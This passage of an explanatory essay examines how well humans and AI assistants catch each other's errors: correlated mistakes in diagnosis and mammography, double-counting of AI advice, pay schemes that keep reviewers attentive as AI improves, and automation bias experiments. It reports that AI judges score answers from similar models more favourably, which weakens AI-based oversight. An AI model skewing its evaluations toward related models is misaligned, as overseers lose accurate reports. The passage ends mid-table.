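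Groups of five physicians did better than individuals, missing the diagnosis in 22 percent of cases, and they listed it in 55 to 65 percent of the cases that a language model missed. Yet their coincident-failure ratio was higher than the individuals', at about 1.6 to 2.0, probably because pooling five opinions removes one person's slips and leaves the cases that are hard for almost everyone. The groups were still more useful as a check on the AI, which is another reason to read the ratio together with the error rates.

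Zöller and colleagues also found that when a physician and a language model were both wrong, they were less likely than usual to put the same diagnosis first. Two different wrong answers are much better for a reviewer than one shared wrong answer, because the disagreement gives her a reason to look again. The coincident-failure ratio counts both cases the same way. The benefit of disagreement largely disappears when there are only two possible answers, such as whether someone is eligible for benefits, because two wrong answers are then always the same.

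The study used 2024-era language models. The platform's editors had picked cases partly for their teaching value, which may explain why physicians did so badly. The physicians worked without seeing the AI's answers, so the study shows how much independent judgment there was to combine. Less may remain in a clinic where the AI's answer is already on the screen.

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 418,041 women in which individual radiologists detected 73 percent of cancers. If two readers each missed 27 percent and their errors were independent, both would miss the same 7 percent or so of cancers. Double reading followed by a consensus discussion missed 15 percent. Some of that gap may come from radiologists dropping a correct suspicion during discussion,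 but much of it is probably due to cancers that are hard for anyone to see.

Jiang and colleagues asked whether cancers that radiologists miss are also hard for AI. They studied 729 cancers from an Australian screening programme in women whose earlier mammograms had been reported as normal by two radiologists. Experienced radiologists reviewed the earlier images and judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible and should have led to action. Two AI systems detected 83.0 and 79.8 percent of these missed cancers, compared with 89.5 and 87.3 percent of the cancers classed as true screen-detected ones. The AI systems therefore failed about 1.6 times as often on the cancers that people had missed. They also did worse on cancers whose location two radiologists marked differently.

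The AI systems still detected about four in five of the missed cancers, so they could help even after two human readings. How much they would help in a screening programme depends on whether they can find the cancers in the earlier images and on how many healthy women they would recall, which a detection rate alone doesn't measure.

People and AI may also miss different kinds of cancer. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, 15 of 95 cancers were missed by at least one human first reader, and eight were missed by the AI. Masses made up seven of the AI's eight misses and seven of the 15 human misses, and the masses the AI missed were smaller on average. The human misses also included four areas of asymmetry or increased density, a type the AI never missed. These counts are very small, and the human figure pools several readers. But they suggest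 why a hospital might restrict an AI to the types of case where it shares few errors with people. Amoei and colleagues recommend this when an audit shows where the shared errors cluster.

### When the assistant resembles the AI under review

If an AI assistant does part of the checking, its errors can overlap with those of the AI that produced the work as well as with the reviewer's. The assistant may miss few errors in general but many of those made by a drafting tool built on the same language model. According to Ghanem, this is because a model that tends to make a certain mistake also tends to miss it when checking. Buying the assistant from another company may not solve this. IEEE 1012, the engineering standard for independent verification, defines independence as technical, managerial and financial, and Ghanem points out that two companies can meet all three criteria while licensing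 the same model or training on the same public text.

Measurements show that AI models from different companies share errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity between models that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions by chance. The measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest value that difference could have, so 0 means independent and 1 means identical. Two models that choose different wrong answers count as disagreeing.

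Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so the shared difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's argument doesn't seem to explain most of the trend. Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge rated 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51 percent on the multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent.

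If a referee's assistant behaved like these judges, it would flag fewer problems in drafts by a similar AI, and the referee might take that as a sign that the drafts were good. Goel and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test models that are now well out of date, and they say their results show correlation, not causation. It is unclear whether the trend has continued in current models, but an organisation can test its own pair of models by comparing how often the assistant misses the drafter's real errors with how often it misses planted ones.

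In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro describes the three as effectively one oracle with noise. But part of that correlation reflects the fact that nobody could have known the outcomes in advance, because he measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. By that measure, two forecasters who both sensibly said 30 percent to every question would have a correlation of 1, even if 30 percent of the events happened and neither had made a mistake. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which would make the models unusually alike, but people answering the same 568 questions would have been a better comparison.

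In a small experiment, Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of five short programs and had four AI reviewers, from three model families, check each program five times. One program broke a medical coding rule that certain codes for external causes may not be listed as the main diagnosis, and all four reviewers missed the bug every time. Another program swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. One reviewer found that bug every time, and the other three never did. A second opinion from a different developer would have helped with the aircraft bug but not the medical coding one.

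Automated tests that spelled out the required behaviour caught all five bugs, although Zietsman wrote the tests knowing where the bugs were. Ghanem argues more generally that rule-based tools and mathematical proofs don't share a language model's blind spots for the types of error they cover. A benefits office, for example, might use a simple program to compare the wage in a draft ruling with the payroll record. Someone still has to write the rules, and tests can't catch errors that no rule covers.

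### Counting the same evidence twice

How much an AI's advice should change a reviewer's mind depends on what evidence the advice is based on. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. A flag from either one, considered alone, means the patient has a 6.5 percent chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient on separate evidence, the chance is 83 percent, high enough to start treatment that neither flag would justify alone.

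Now suppose the AI had only read the doctor's notes and agreed with them. The chance would still be 6.5 percent, but a doctor who took the AI's flag as a second finding would think it was 83 percent. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, which means treating advice as new evidence when it rests partly on evidence you already have.

An AI can repeat a human's judgment because it answers second. Amoei and colleagues cite a later analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial of doctors working with a language model. When the model answered after the doctor, it repeated all of the doctor's listed diagnoses in 48 percent of cases. When it answered first, its list contained all of them in only 3 percent. A doctor who took the model's second answer as confirmation would mostly have been relying on her own opinion.

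A simple example shows how much double-counting increases a reviewer's error. Suppose she is estimating how far a number, such as a claimant's overpayment, is from its usual value. This difference averages zero and has a variance of 1. She sees a signal equal to the true difference plus random noise, which also has a variance of 1. Because the noise varies as much as the true difference, her best estimate is half the signal. Her error is then half the true difference minus half the noise, so her average squared error is 1/4 + 1/4, or 0.50.

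An AI reports the same signal back to her. If she recognises it, she keeps her estimate. If she mistakes it for a second, independent measurement, she uses the usual formula, adding the two signals and dividing by three, so her estimate rises from half of the signal to two thirds of it. Her error is now one third of the true number minus two thirds of the noise, and its average square is 1/9 + 4/9, or 0.56. She believes it is 0.33, the value for two independent signals, so she is more confident than she was without the AI but less accurate.

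If a reviewer making a yes-or-no decision picks whichever answer seems more likely, hearing her own view repeated changes her confidence but not her choice. Confidence still matters when she is deciding whether to treat a patient, or whether to sign a ruling or keep checking. And when the AI repeats only some of her evidence, double-counting gives that part too much weight and can reverse her answer.

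Amin and colleagues generalise this into a model with two main quantities. One is the AI's precision, which represents its capability and equals 1 divided by the variance of its noise. The other is the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the reviewer already has. They assume that she knows her own precision and the AI's but treats their evidence as entirely separate. Her average squared error is then 1/T + 2 × overlap × AI precision / T², where T is the sum of the reviewer's precision, the AI's precision and the precision of what she knew beforehand. The first term is the error she expects, and the second is the error the overlap adds. In the repeated-signal case, T is 3, the overlap is 1 and the AI's precision is 1, which gives 1/3 + 2/9, or 0.56 again.

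The model predicts one of three patterns, depending on the amount of overlap. The table gives an example of each, with the reviewer's own precision and the precision of her prior knowledge both set to 1.

| Share of AI's evidence she already has | Reviewer alone is most accurate | Reviewer with AI is most accurate | AI alone is most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter (low) | never | AI precision up to 2.6 | above 2.6 |
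| Two thirds (middle) | AI precision below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1.1 | above 1.1 |
| Nine tenths (high) | AI precision below 1 | never | above 1 |

When the overlap is less than half, even a weak AI adds more new evidence than repetition, so the reviewer always gains from seeing its output. In the middle range, which runs from a half to three quarters in this example, the AI makes her judgment worse unless it is precise enough for the new evidence to outweigh the double-counting. Above three quarters, the two together never outperform the better of them alone, however capable the AI is.

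In all three patterns, a capable enough AI does better alone than with her. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "ultimately unavoidable" as AI improves if people don't get better at using it. Their conclusion depends largely on that condition, because in the same model a reviewer who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse with the AI than without it, and the two together would never do worse than the AI alone. The comparison also covers only accuracy, not other reasons for wanting a person to decide.

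Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mostly on the field. If a better AI draws more evidence from the same pool as its predecessor, the share of that evidence the reviewer already knows stays about the same. An assistant that reads only the case file will therefore overlap heavily with a referee who has also read it, however capable the assistant becomes. They propose training the AI to predict what people miss, and giving the reviewer either an interface that separates new information from what she already knows or training that helps her tell them apart.

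### Do people really double-count?

The early evidence comes from radiology, where the doctor's and the AI's judgments probably overlap heavily because both look at the same image. In *Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz had professional radiologists diagnose X-rays with and without AI predictions. The radiologists gave probabilities, and an expert panel's diagnoses served as the correct answers. Amin and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of correlation neglect. They report that the AI's predictions made diagnoses worse in some circumstances because radiologists combined them imperfectly with their own judgment.

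Worse diagnoses aren't enough to show double-counting, because a radiologist who allowed perfectly for the overlap could still do badly by giving the AI too much or too little weight. Telling these mistakes apart requires the probabilities that the radiologist and the AI each gave alone, as well as the final answer.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the overlap model by the same six researchers, uses one quantity for how far a person allows for the overlap and another for trust, meaning how much weight she gives the AI compared with a perfect reasoner who shared her view of the overlap. Low trust partly cancels double-counting. If a person ignores the overlap completely but trusts the AI fully, a weak AI can harm her decisions once the overlap passes a half. If she still ignores the overlap but gives the AI half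 the proper weight, it can harm them only when the overlap is above three quarters. Persuading such a reviewer to trust a weak, redundant assistant more would therefore make her decisions worse. With a strong assistant, low trust leads her to make too little use of good advice.

Kong and colleagues fitted their model to ChatBench, an existing experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw an answer from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. Across the 2,199 usable pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 61.2 to 82.4 percent. Workers with GPT-4o were right 85.1 percent of the time, less often than GPT-4o alone (88.4 percent). Workers with Llama did about as well as Llama alone.

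Kong and colleagues found little support for strict correlation neglect, in which workers ignore the overlap entirely. Assuming this made the model fit the data much worse. The larger problem was that workers trusted the AI too little, giving its evidence a little over a quarter of the proper weight. In a simulation, when the worker and the AI disagreed, a rule picked the answer more likely to be right, based only on confidence and average accuracy. The rule raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama, apparently because workers could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong.

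ChatBench was a weak test of double-counting, however, because the workers and the AI shared little evidence. Kong and colleagues estimated that workers already had only 7 percent of GPT-4o's evidence and 13 percent of Llama's, so they couldn't measure precisely how far workers allowed for the overlap. The overlap was highest in mathematics, at about 20 percent, and close to zero in moral reasoning. A referee and an assistant that have both read the same file probably share much more. The workers were also answering exam questions that many of them found hard, not reviewing someone's work, and an AI that knows the subject better gives people in that position mostly new evidence.

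## Will a reviewer still look closely when the AI is almost always right?

Even an easy error gets through if the reviewer has no reason to look for it. Her employer learns whether some of her rulings were right when a claimant appeals or an auditor reopens a file, but it can't see whether she read the evidence or just signed. When the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who copies it has almost the same record as one who checks every page.

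### What it takes to make looking worthwhile

Suppose the employer pays the referee a bonus, w, for each ruling that turns out to be right. Let p be the chance that the answer she would copy is wrong, Δ (delta) the chance that a look corrects a wrong answer, and e the cost to her of looking. If she copies, she is right with probability 1 − p. If she looks, she is right with probability 1 − p + pΔ. Looking therefore raises her expected bonus by w × p × Δ, and she gains from it only if that covers her cost:

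w ≥ e/(pΔ)

Suppose a look takes the referee about three minutes, which costs her $2 at $40 an hour, and corrects four in five of the AI's wrong answers. If the AI is wrong 5 percent of the time, the bonus has to be at least 2/(0.05 × 0.8), or $50 per correct ruling, to make looking worthwhile. A referee who looks is right 99 percent of the time, so the employer pays an average of $49.50 per ruling for $2 worth of effort. Nearly all of that money goes to rulings that would have been right anyway.

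Now the employer adds an assistant that removes 80 percent of the errors before the draft reaches her. The chance that a copied answer is wrong falls to 1 percent, so if an independent look still costs $2, the bonus must rise to $250. The bonus would stay at $50 if the assistant also cut the cost of looking by 80 percent. But an assistant mostly makes it cheaper to check what it has found, and an independent look is meant to find what it has missed. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. If she could correct only two in five of them, the bonus would have to be $500.

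All this assumes that the employer can find out which rulings were right. If it treats a ruling as correct because the referee signed it, copying always earns the bonus, so even a larger bonus gives her no reason to look.

### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this problem the human–AI contracting paradox, in a 2025 paper of that name. They consider AI tools that fail rarely but unpredictably, and whose failures can be expensive, according to a summary in Knowledge at Wharton. Because a reviewer can't tell which outputs are suspect, she has to check all of them. As the AI's error rate falls, the pay needed to keep her checking rises in inverse proportion, so each check costs the employer more and finds fewer errors.

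A check can therefore be worth the reviewer's effort but not worth what the employer must pay for it. If a wrong ruling does $1,000 of harm, a look at the drafts of an AI that is wrong 5 percent of the time prevents $40 of harm on average, for $2 of effort. But the employer would have to pay $49.50 to get the reviewer to look. With these figures, a look is worth the effort whenever the AI is wrong more than 0.25 percent of the time, while the bonus prevents more harm than it costs only when the AI is wrong more than 5.6 percent of the time. The gap between these thresholds is narrower if the bonus replaces part of a salary the employer would have paid anyway.

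Knowledge at Wharton lists three ways a rational employer might respond. It could limit or delay its use of AI, let the AI decide alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

The paradox also depends on limited liability, meaning that the referee's pay can't go below zero. If the employer could fine her $250 for each wrong ruling when p is 1 percent, she would have as much reason to look as a $250 bonus would give her. Only 0.2 percent of rulings would be wrong after she looked, so the fines would average 50 cents per ruling, and basic pay of $2.50 per ruling would cover the fines and her effort. But she would also be fined for errors she had looked for and missed, and few people would take a job on those terms.

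### Incentive collapse

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that, under any payment rule that depends only on whether the reviewer's final answers are right, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. They call this incentive collapse. The result covers bonuses for overall accuracy, random spot checks and payment for agreeing with other reviewers. It assumes that the reviewer knows the payment rule and the AI's error rate, and chooses the level of effort that suits her best.

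How fast the required pay rises as p falls depends on the payment rule. For a simple bonus per correct answer, pay has to rise at least in proportion to 1/p, and Bastani and Cachon's result is a special case of this. For more complicated rules, Yin and colleagues prove a minimum that rises only with the logarithm of 1/p. When p falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, 1/p grows fivefold but its logarithm grows by only about half.

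An employer could instead pay the referee only if all 100 rulings in a batch are right. If the AI's error rate p is 1 percent, she has a 37 percent chance of a perfect batch if she copies every answer and an 82 percent chance if she looks at every one. Looking costs her $200 in total, so a bonus of about $442 is enough to make it worthwhile. The employer would then pay an average of $3.62 per ruling, compared with $249.50 for separate bonuses. But if the AI's error rate fell to 0.1 percent, the same scheme would cost $26 per ruling, so the batches would have to get larger as the AI got better. The employer would also have to find out whether every ruling in the batch was right, and a referee who learned of one mistake would have no reason to look at the rest.

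Yin and colleagues' own remedy is to plant errors. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a small, random share of tasks, called sentinel tasks, and pays the reviewer a bonus for each one she corrects. If 5 percent of the referee's drafts are sentinels, a bonus of $50 is again enough to make her look. But she now earns it only on the 4 percent of drafts where she corrects a planted error, so the employer pays an average of $2 per draft, which equals the cost of her effort. A reviewer who copies the AI earns no bonus, because the AI is always wrong on sentinel tasks. The size of the bonus no longer depends on the AI's natural error rate.

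The remedy works only if the employer can produce convincing mistakes and knows the right answer to each. It can easily alter the AI's output on a large scale, but the altered answers may not resemble natural errors. It can also reuse genuine AI mistakes that people have already corrected, but these are limited in number. If the referee can tell which drafts are sentinels, she will look only at those. Each sentinel also costs something to prepare. And if planted errors are easier to spot than the AI's own, as the overlap between human and AI mistakes suggests they may be, she could collect most of the bonuses and still miss many real errors.

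Much of the saving comes from paying for corrections instead of correct answers, which an employer could do without planting sentinels. At an error rate of 1 percent, it could pay the referee $250 for each real AI error she corrected. She would earn that about once in 125 rulings, an average of $2 per ruling. Yin and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only payments based on whether the final answer is right. In practice, though, someone would have to confirm each correction, the employer would need a good estimate of p, and the referee might go months without a payment. Sentinels make the payments more regular.

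Yin and colleagues tested their method on a survey of American voters and a set of protein data, using labels that people supply with AI help to estimate a statistic. Compared with standard methods, it cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80 percent on the survey and 70 percent on the protein data. But the labellers' effort was calculated from the model's formulas, so these results don't show that reviewers respond to sentinels as the theory predicts.

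### When adequate work becomes too easy

AI can make it harder for employers to buy careful work even if the chance of error stays the same. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a worker who can do careful work, which always succeeds, or adequate work, which succeeds only some of the time. They assume that AI reduces the effort of both, but more so for adequate work, because studies of writing and customer support found that AI made an acceptable standard much easier to reach, especially for weaker workers.

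To get careful work, the employer has to pay a bonus for success that is at least the cost of the extra effort divided by the increase in the chance of success, the same formula as for the referee. Suppose a successful report is worth $200 to the employer. Careful work costs the worker $20 of effort and always succeeds, while adequate work costs $12 and succeeds 80 percent of the time. The bonus then has to be at least $8/0.2, or $40. With a $40 bonus the employer keeps $160, compared with an average of $148 if it pays $12 for adequate work.

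AI then cuts the cost of careful work to $16 and of adequate work to $2. The bonus for careful work rises to $70, which would leave the employer only $130, so the employer switches to adequate work, pays $2 and keeps $158. The worker used to gain $20 and now only breaks even, and the employer is $2 worse off than before AI. Careful work with AI would have created $184 of value for the two of them combined. Fahn and colleagues show that this can happen even though both sides lose, because workers may adopt the AI on their own and employers then have to adjust.

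They distinguish good jobs, which carry discretion and responsibility for quality, from bad jobs, which consist of narrower, standardised tasks that need only satisfactory results. The model covers jobs in general, but reviewing fits it, and a referee's job could shrink in this way to signing drafts. The change can also favour workers. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, identify a free-riding effect, in which better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed when the worker shirks, so the worker's pay has to rise. Whether reviewers end up with higher pay or narrower jobs depends on whether employers still want careful work at the higher wage.

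### Would a less reliable AI be better?

In 2020, the economists Athey, Bryan and Gans argued that an organisation may do better with a worse AI. If the AI often makes the final decision, what the person finds out rarely affects the outcome, so she has less reason to investigate. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), this implies leaving decisions to people, or even limiting investment in the AI's reliability, when what people learn is valuable enough.

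The organisation in their model chooses both how good the AI is and who has the final say. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) explains the four combinations. If the AI has the final say, it may be good enough to replace the person, or wrong often enough to keep her alert. If the person has the final say, the AI may help her, or it may be "antagonistic", recommending things she dislikes so that she makes the effort to argue against them. Athey's example is a hiring manager who prefers people like himself. An unbiased AI gives him a reason to read every application, because he has to make a case for his favourites, but he is still biased. Letting the AI overrule him would deal with the bias, but he would then stop reading the applications.

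The referee's formula shows when holding back reliability helps. Suppose she gains $100 from getting a ruling right, in pay, pride and reputation combined. Looking still costs her $2 and corrects four in five errors, so she looks only if the AI is wrong at least 2.5 percent of the time.

| AI's error rate | Does she look? | Rulings still wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | yes | 1.0% |
| 2.5% | yes | 0.5% |
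| 2% | no | 2.0% |
| 1% | no | 1.0% |
| 0.4% | no | 0.4% |

An employer that upgraded from the AI with a 5 percent error rate to the one with a 2 percent error rate would double the number of wrong rulings. It would do better to stop at 2.5 percent until it could get an AI with an error rate below 0.5 percent, which would make fewer errors alone than the 2.5 percent AI does with an attentive referee. The employer also has no reason to hold back if it can keep the referee attentive another way, such as by planting errors. A planted error gives her the same reason to look as a real one, and the employer can correct it if she misses it.

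There is little experimental evidence that reviewers do better with a less accurate AI. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications by the applicants' mathematical ability. Some had an AI that was right 85 percent of the time, others had one that was right 75 percent of the time, and others had none. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application. The economist Jason Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that the recruiters were right 72.3 percent of the time without AI, 75.4 percent with the weaker AI and 74.4 percent with the better one. Recruiters with the weaker AI did significantly better than those with the better one only on a measure that took their confidence into account.

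Collins points out that the better AI would have scored 85 percent without any recruiters, so making them more attentive was the wrong goal. He also notes that the two groups read different descriptions of their AI. For instance, one was told it had performed "very well" and the other "well", and any of the differences in wording might have changed how hard the recruiters worked. The task had known answers and suited the AI, and the recruiters were less accurate than either version, but neither may be true for a referee who has heard a claimant testify.

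In theory, too, better AI doesn't always weaken the team. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with limited capacity who divides her effort among projects. If she judges the AI correctly, a more capable AI lets her spend less effort on each project and complete more of them, so total performance rises. Performance can fall only if she overestimates the AI and withdraws too much effort, and then only over a certain range of AI capability. The model measures performance by total reward, which suits a worker whose failed projects earn nothing more than it suits a referee whose wrong rulings hurt someone.

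The employer's interest differs from the worker's in this model too, because the employer pays to run the AI on every project. It would prefer that she do fewer projects and take more care over each. A worker who underestimates the AI does roughly that, so correcting her belief can reduce the employer's profit. Qi and Wang also consider charging workers part of the AI's running cost, which makes them more careful but can discourage them from using an expensive AI.

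### Reasons to look other than pay

Referees have reasons besides bonuses to check rulings. A mistake can damage a reviewer's reputation or expose her to discipline or a lawsuit, and many professionals would be ashamed to sign something they hadn't read. In the formula, w can stand for anything a reviewer gains by being right or loses by being wrong.

But a financial or reputational stake in the result gives a referee less reason to look as the AI improves. Suppose being blamed for a wrong ruling would cost her $1,000 and she expects blame one time in four, so each wrong ruling costs her $250 on average. If the AI is wrong 5 percent of the time, signing without looking costs her an average of $12.50 per ruling, well above the $2 cost of looking. At 1 percent it costs her $2.50, and below 0.8 percent it costs less than looking, so she signs. She may also expect less blame than this. Entrepreneur's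 *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports a Wharton survey of more than 1,000 business leaders, in which about a quarter held the employee using the AI responsible for a serious mistake. Another quarter blamed that employee's manager, and a similar share blamed the company's risk team.

A judge's shame at signing a ruling she hasn't read doesn't depend on how often the AI is wrong. It is just as strong when the error rate is 0.1 percent. Her fear of discipline for not reading the file doesn't weaken either, provided someone can tell whether she read it. Norms of this kind are the best reply to the paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary, professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but the summary gives no measurements, and the effect of norms probably differs between a judge and someone paid by the case.

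Cachon also says, in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve outcomes. But reviewers may need a reason to look closely as well as an easier way to do it. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only under certain conditions, especially when an explanation was easier to follow than the task was to do unaided and users had a real incentive to get the answer right.

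### When not looking is the right choice

When the AI's error rate is below 0.25 percent, checking its work is not worthwhile, so the referee is right to sign without looking, and no scheme to motivate her to look would be worth having.

Looking closely can also do harm. If the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time, looking closely corrects 0.8 percent of all rulings. If it also turned slightly more than 0.8 percent of the correct rulings into wrong ones, it would add more errors than it removed, and even a very large bonus for correct rulings would give the reviewer no reason to look closely. Reviewers who raised false alarms as often as the unaided law students in the Los Angeles debt study would do more harm than good with a highly accurate AI, unless someone else checked their objections.

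Checking does more than catch today's errors, though. In a model Shumsky presented to a seminar in Singapore (*Use it or Slowly Lose it*, 2026), the effort of verifying AI output also preserves the worker's expertise, so an employer that counted only the corrections would pay for too little checking. Someone also has to keep checking a sample of decisions, or nobody will notice if the AI gets worse.

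The cheapest way to keep a reviewer attentive may be to tell her where the AI is weak. Suppose the AI is wrong on 1 percent of rulings, and all its errors fall in a tenth of cases that she can recognise, such as those that depend on conflicting testimony. It is wrong in 10 percent of those cases, so a $25 bonus is enough, and the employer needs to pay it on only ten of every 100 rulings. That costs about $245, compared with nearly $25,000 when she can't tell which drafts are risky. For the same reason, Knowledge at Wharton advises firms to prefer an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others to a uniformly reliable one. Cachon describes knowing when to trust the AI as a third skill, separate from reviewing its output and fixing it. In the same conversation, Alex Moehring of Purdue University suggested that firms might do better to automate the decisions where the AI is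 highly confident and give people the harder ones.

The saving depends on how many errors fall where the referee expects them. If only half of them were in the recognisable tenth of cases and she reviewed only those cases, 0.6 percent of all rulings would still be wrong, three times as many as if she had reviewed everything.

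## How often do people catch an AI assistant's mistakes?

The pay examples assumed that a referee who looks closely corrects four in five of the AI's wrong answers. Average accuracy can't show whether real reviewers do that well, because a reviewer who accepts every suggestion from a good assistant gets a high score without catching any of its mistakes. The most useful experiments therefore report results separately for cases where the assistant was right and where it was wrong.

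### Wrong suggestions

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image had a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. They made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

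| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was right, the radiologists' experience hardly mattered. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists got more than twice as many images right as the least experienced, but they still got more than half wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias, which means accepting a machine's suggestion despite available information that contradicts it.

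The researchers invented the suggestions, and 12 of the 40 were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. The figures also compare two sets of images, not readings with and without help, so differences between the images may explain part of the gap. They also can't show whether the radiologists deferred to the suggestions or counted them as independent evidence, an error called correlation neglect. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size may be different in a clinic.

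People also follow wrong advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases. A second human reader who sees the first reader's verdict may therefore be no more independent than one who sees an AI's.

Training didn't prevent the problem in a randomised trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

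Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the quality of the reasoning. Physicians with the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 percent, and those with the flawed ones averaged 73.3 percent. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of the first group's cases and 76.1 percent of the second group's. After statistical adjustment, this gap was 18.3 percentage points.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors did no harm on the other three, the adjusted gap on the cases with errors was about 37 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the gap may have been larger for physicians who read the advice. The trial had no untrained group and no group without AI, so it can't show whether training reduced the harm or how the physicians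 would have done alone.

### Errors the assistant doesn't mention

An assistant can also mislead a reviewer by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. The readers saw the same cases both times, so the difficulty of the images can't explain the drop.

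This is evidence of a blind spot. The readers often found these cancers when they read without the AI, but they apparently took the absence of a prompt as reassurance. The AI could still be useful overall. If it missed one cancer in five, losing 32 points of sensitivity on those would lower overall sensitivity by 6.4 points, and a gain of 8 points on the cancers it marked would make up for that. But the additional missed cancers would be ones the AI also missed, which is where a second reader is most valuable.

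The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Its main lesson for a benefits office is that a test of an assistant should include errors it fails to flag, as well as false flags. A referee can dismiss a false flag in a minute or two by checking the document it points to, but when the assistant misses an error, nothing directs the referee to the relevant document.

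### Why rare errors are harder to spot

The assistant was often wrong in all these experiments. In practice, errors are usually rare, and people are more likely to miss something rare even when they are trying to find it. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among pictures of other objects. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did.

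People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before reporting a find. Both habits make sense when most pictures contain nothing to find, because they save time and prevent false alarms. A reviewer with these habits still believes that she has looked, whereas in the incentive problem a reviewer decides that looking isn't worth the effort.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) found the same effect among professionals. The researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases together, so that half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent.

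The rarity of mistakes reduces the benefit of a better AI but doesn't cancel it. In the tool experiment, tools became 50 times rarer, but missed tools fell only about twelvefold, from 3.5 per hundred pictures to 0.3, because people missed a larger share of them. If reviewers of AI drafts behave similarly, a trial with many planted errors will overstate the share of errors they catch on the job. This evidence comes from images, and a referee who reads a ruling line by line against a checklist may be less prone to the effect.

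### Which kind of help misleads

Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments show how much people's success at catching an AI's mistakes depends on what the assistant displays. Ten separate groups of about 72 online raters each saw a different part of the AI's output, with warnings that it might be misleading. The table covers the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the AI's own verdict, whether or not the raters saw it.

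| What the raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
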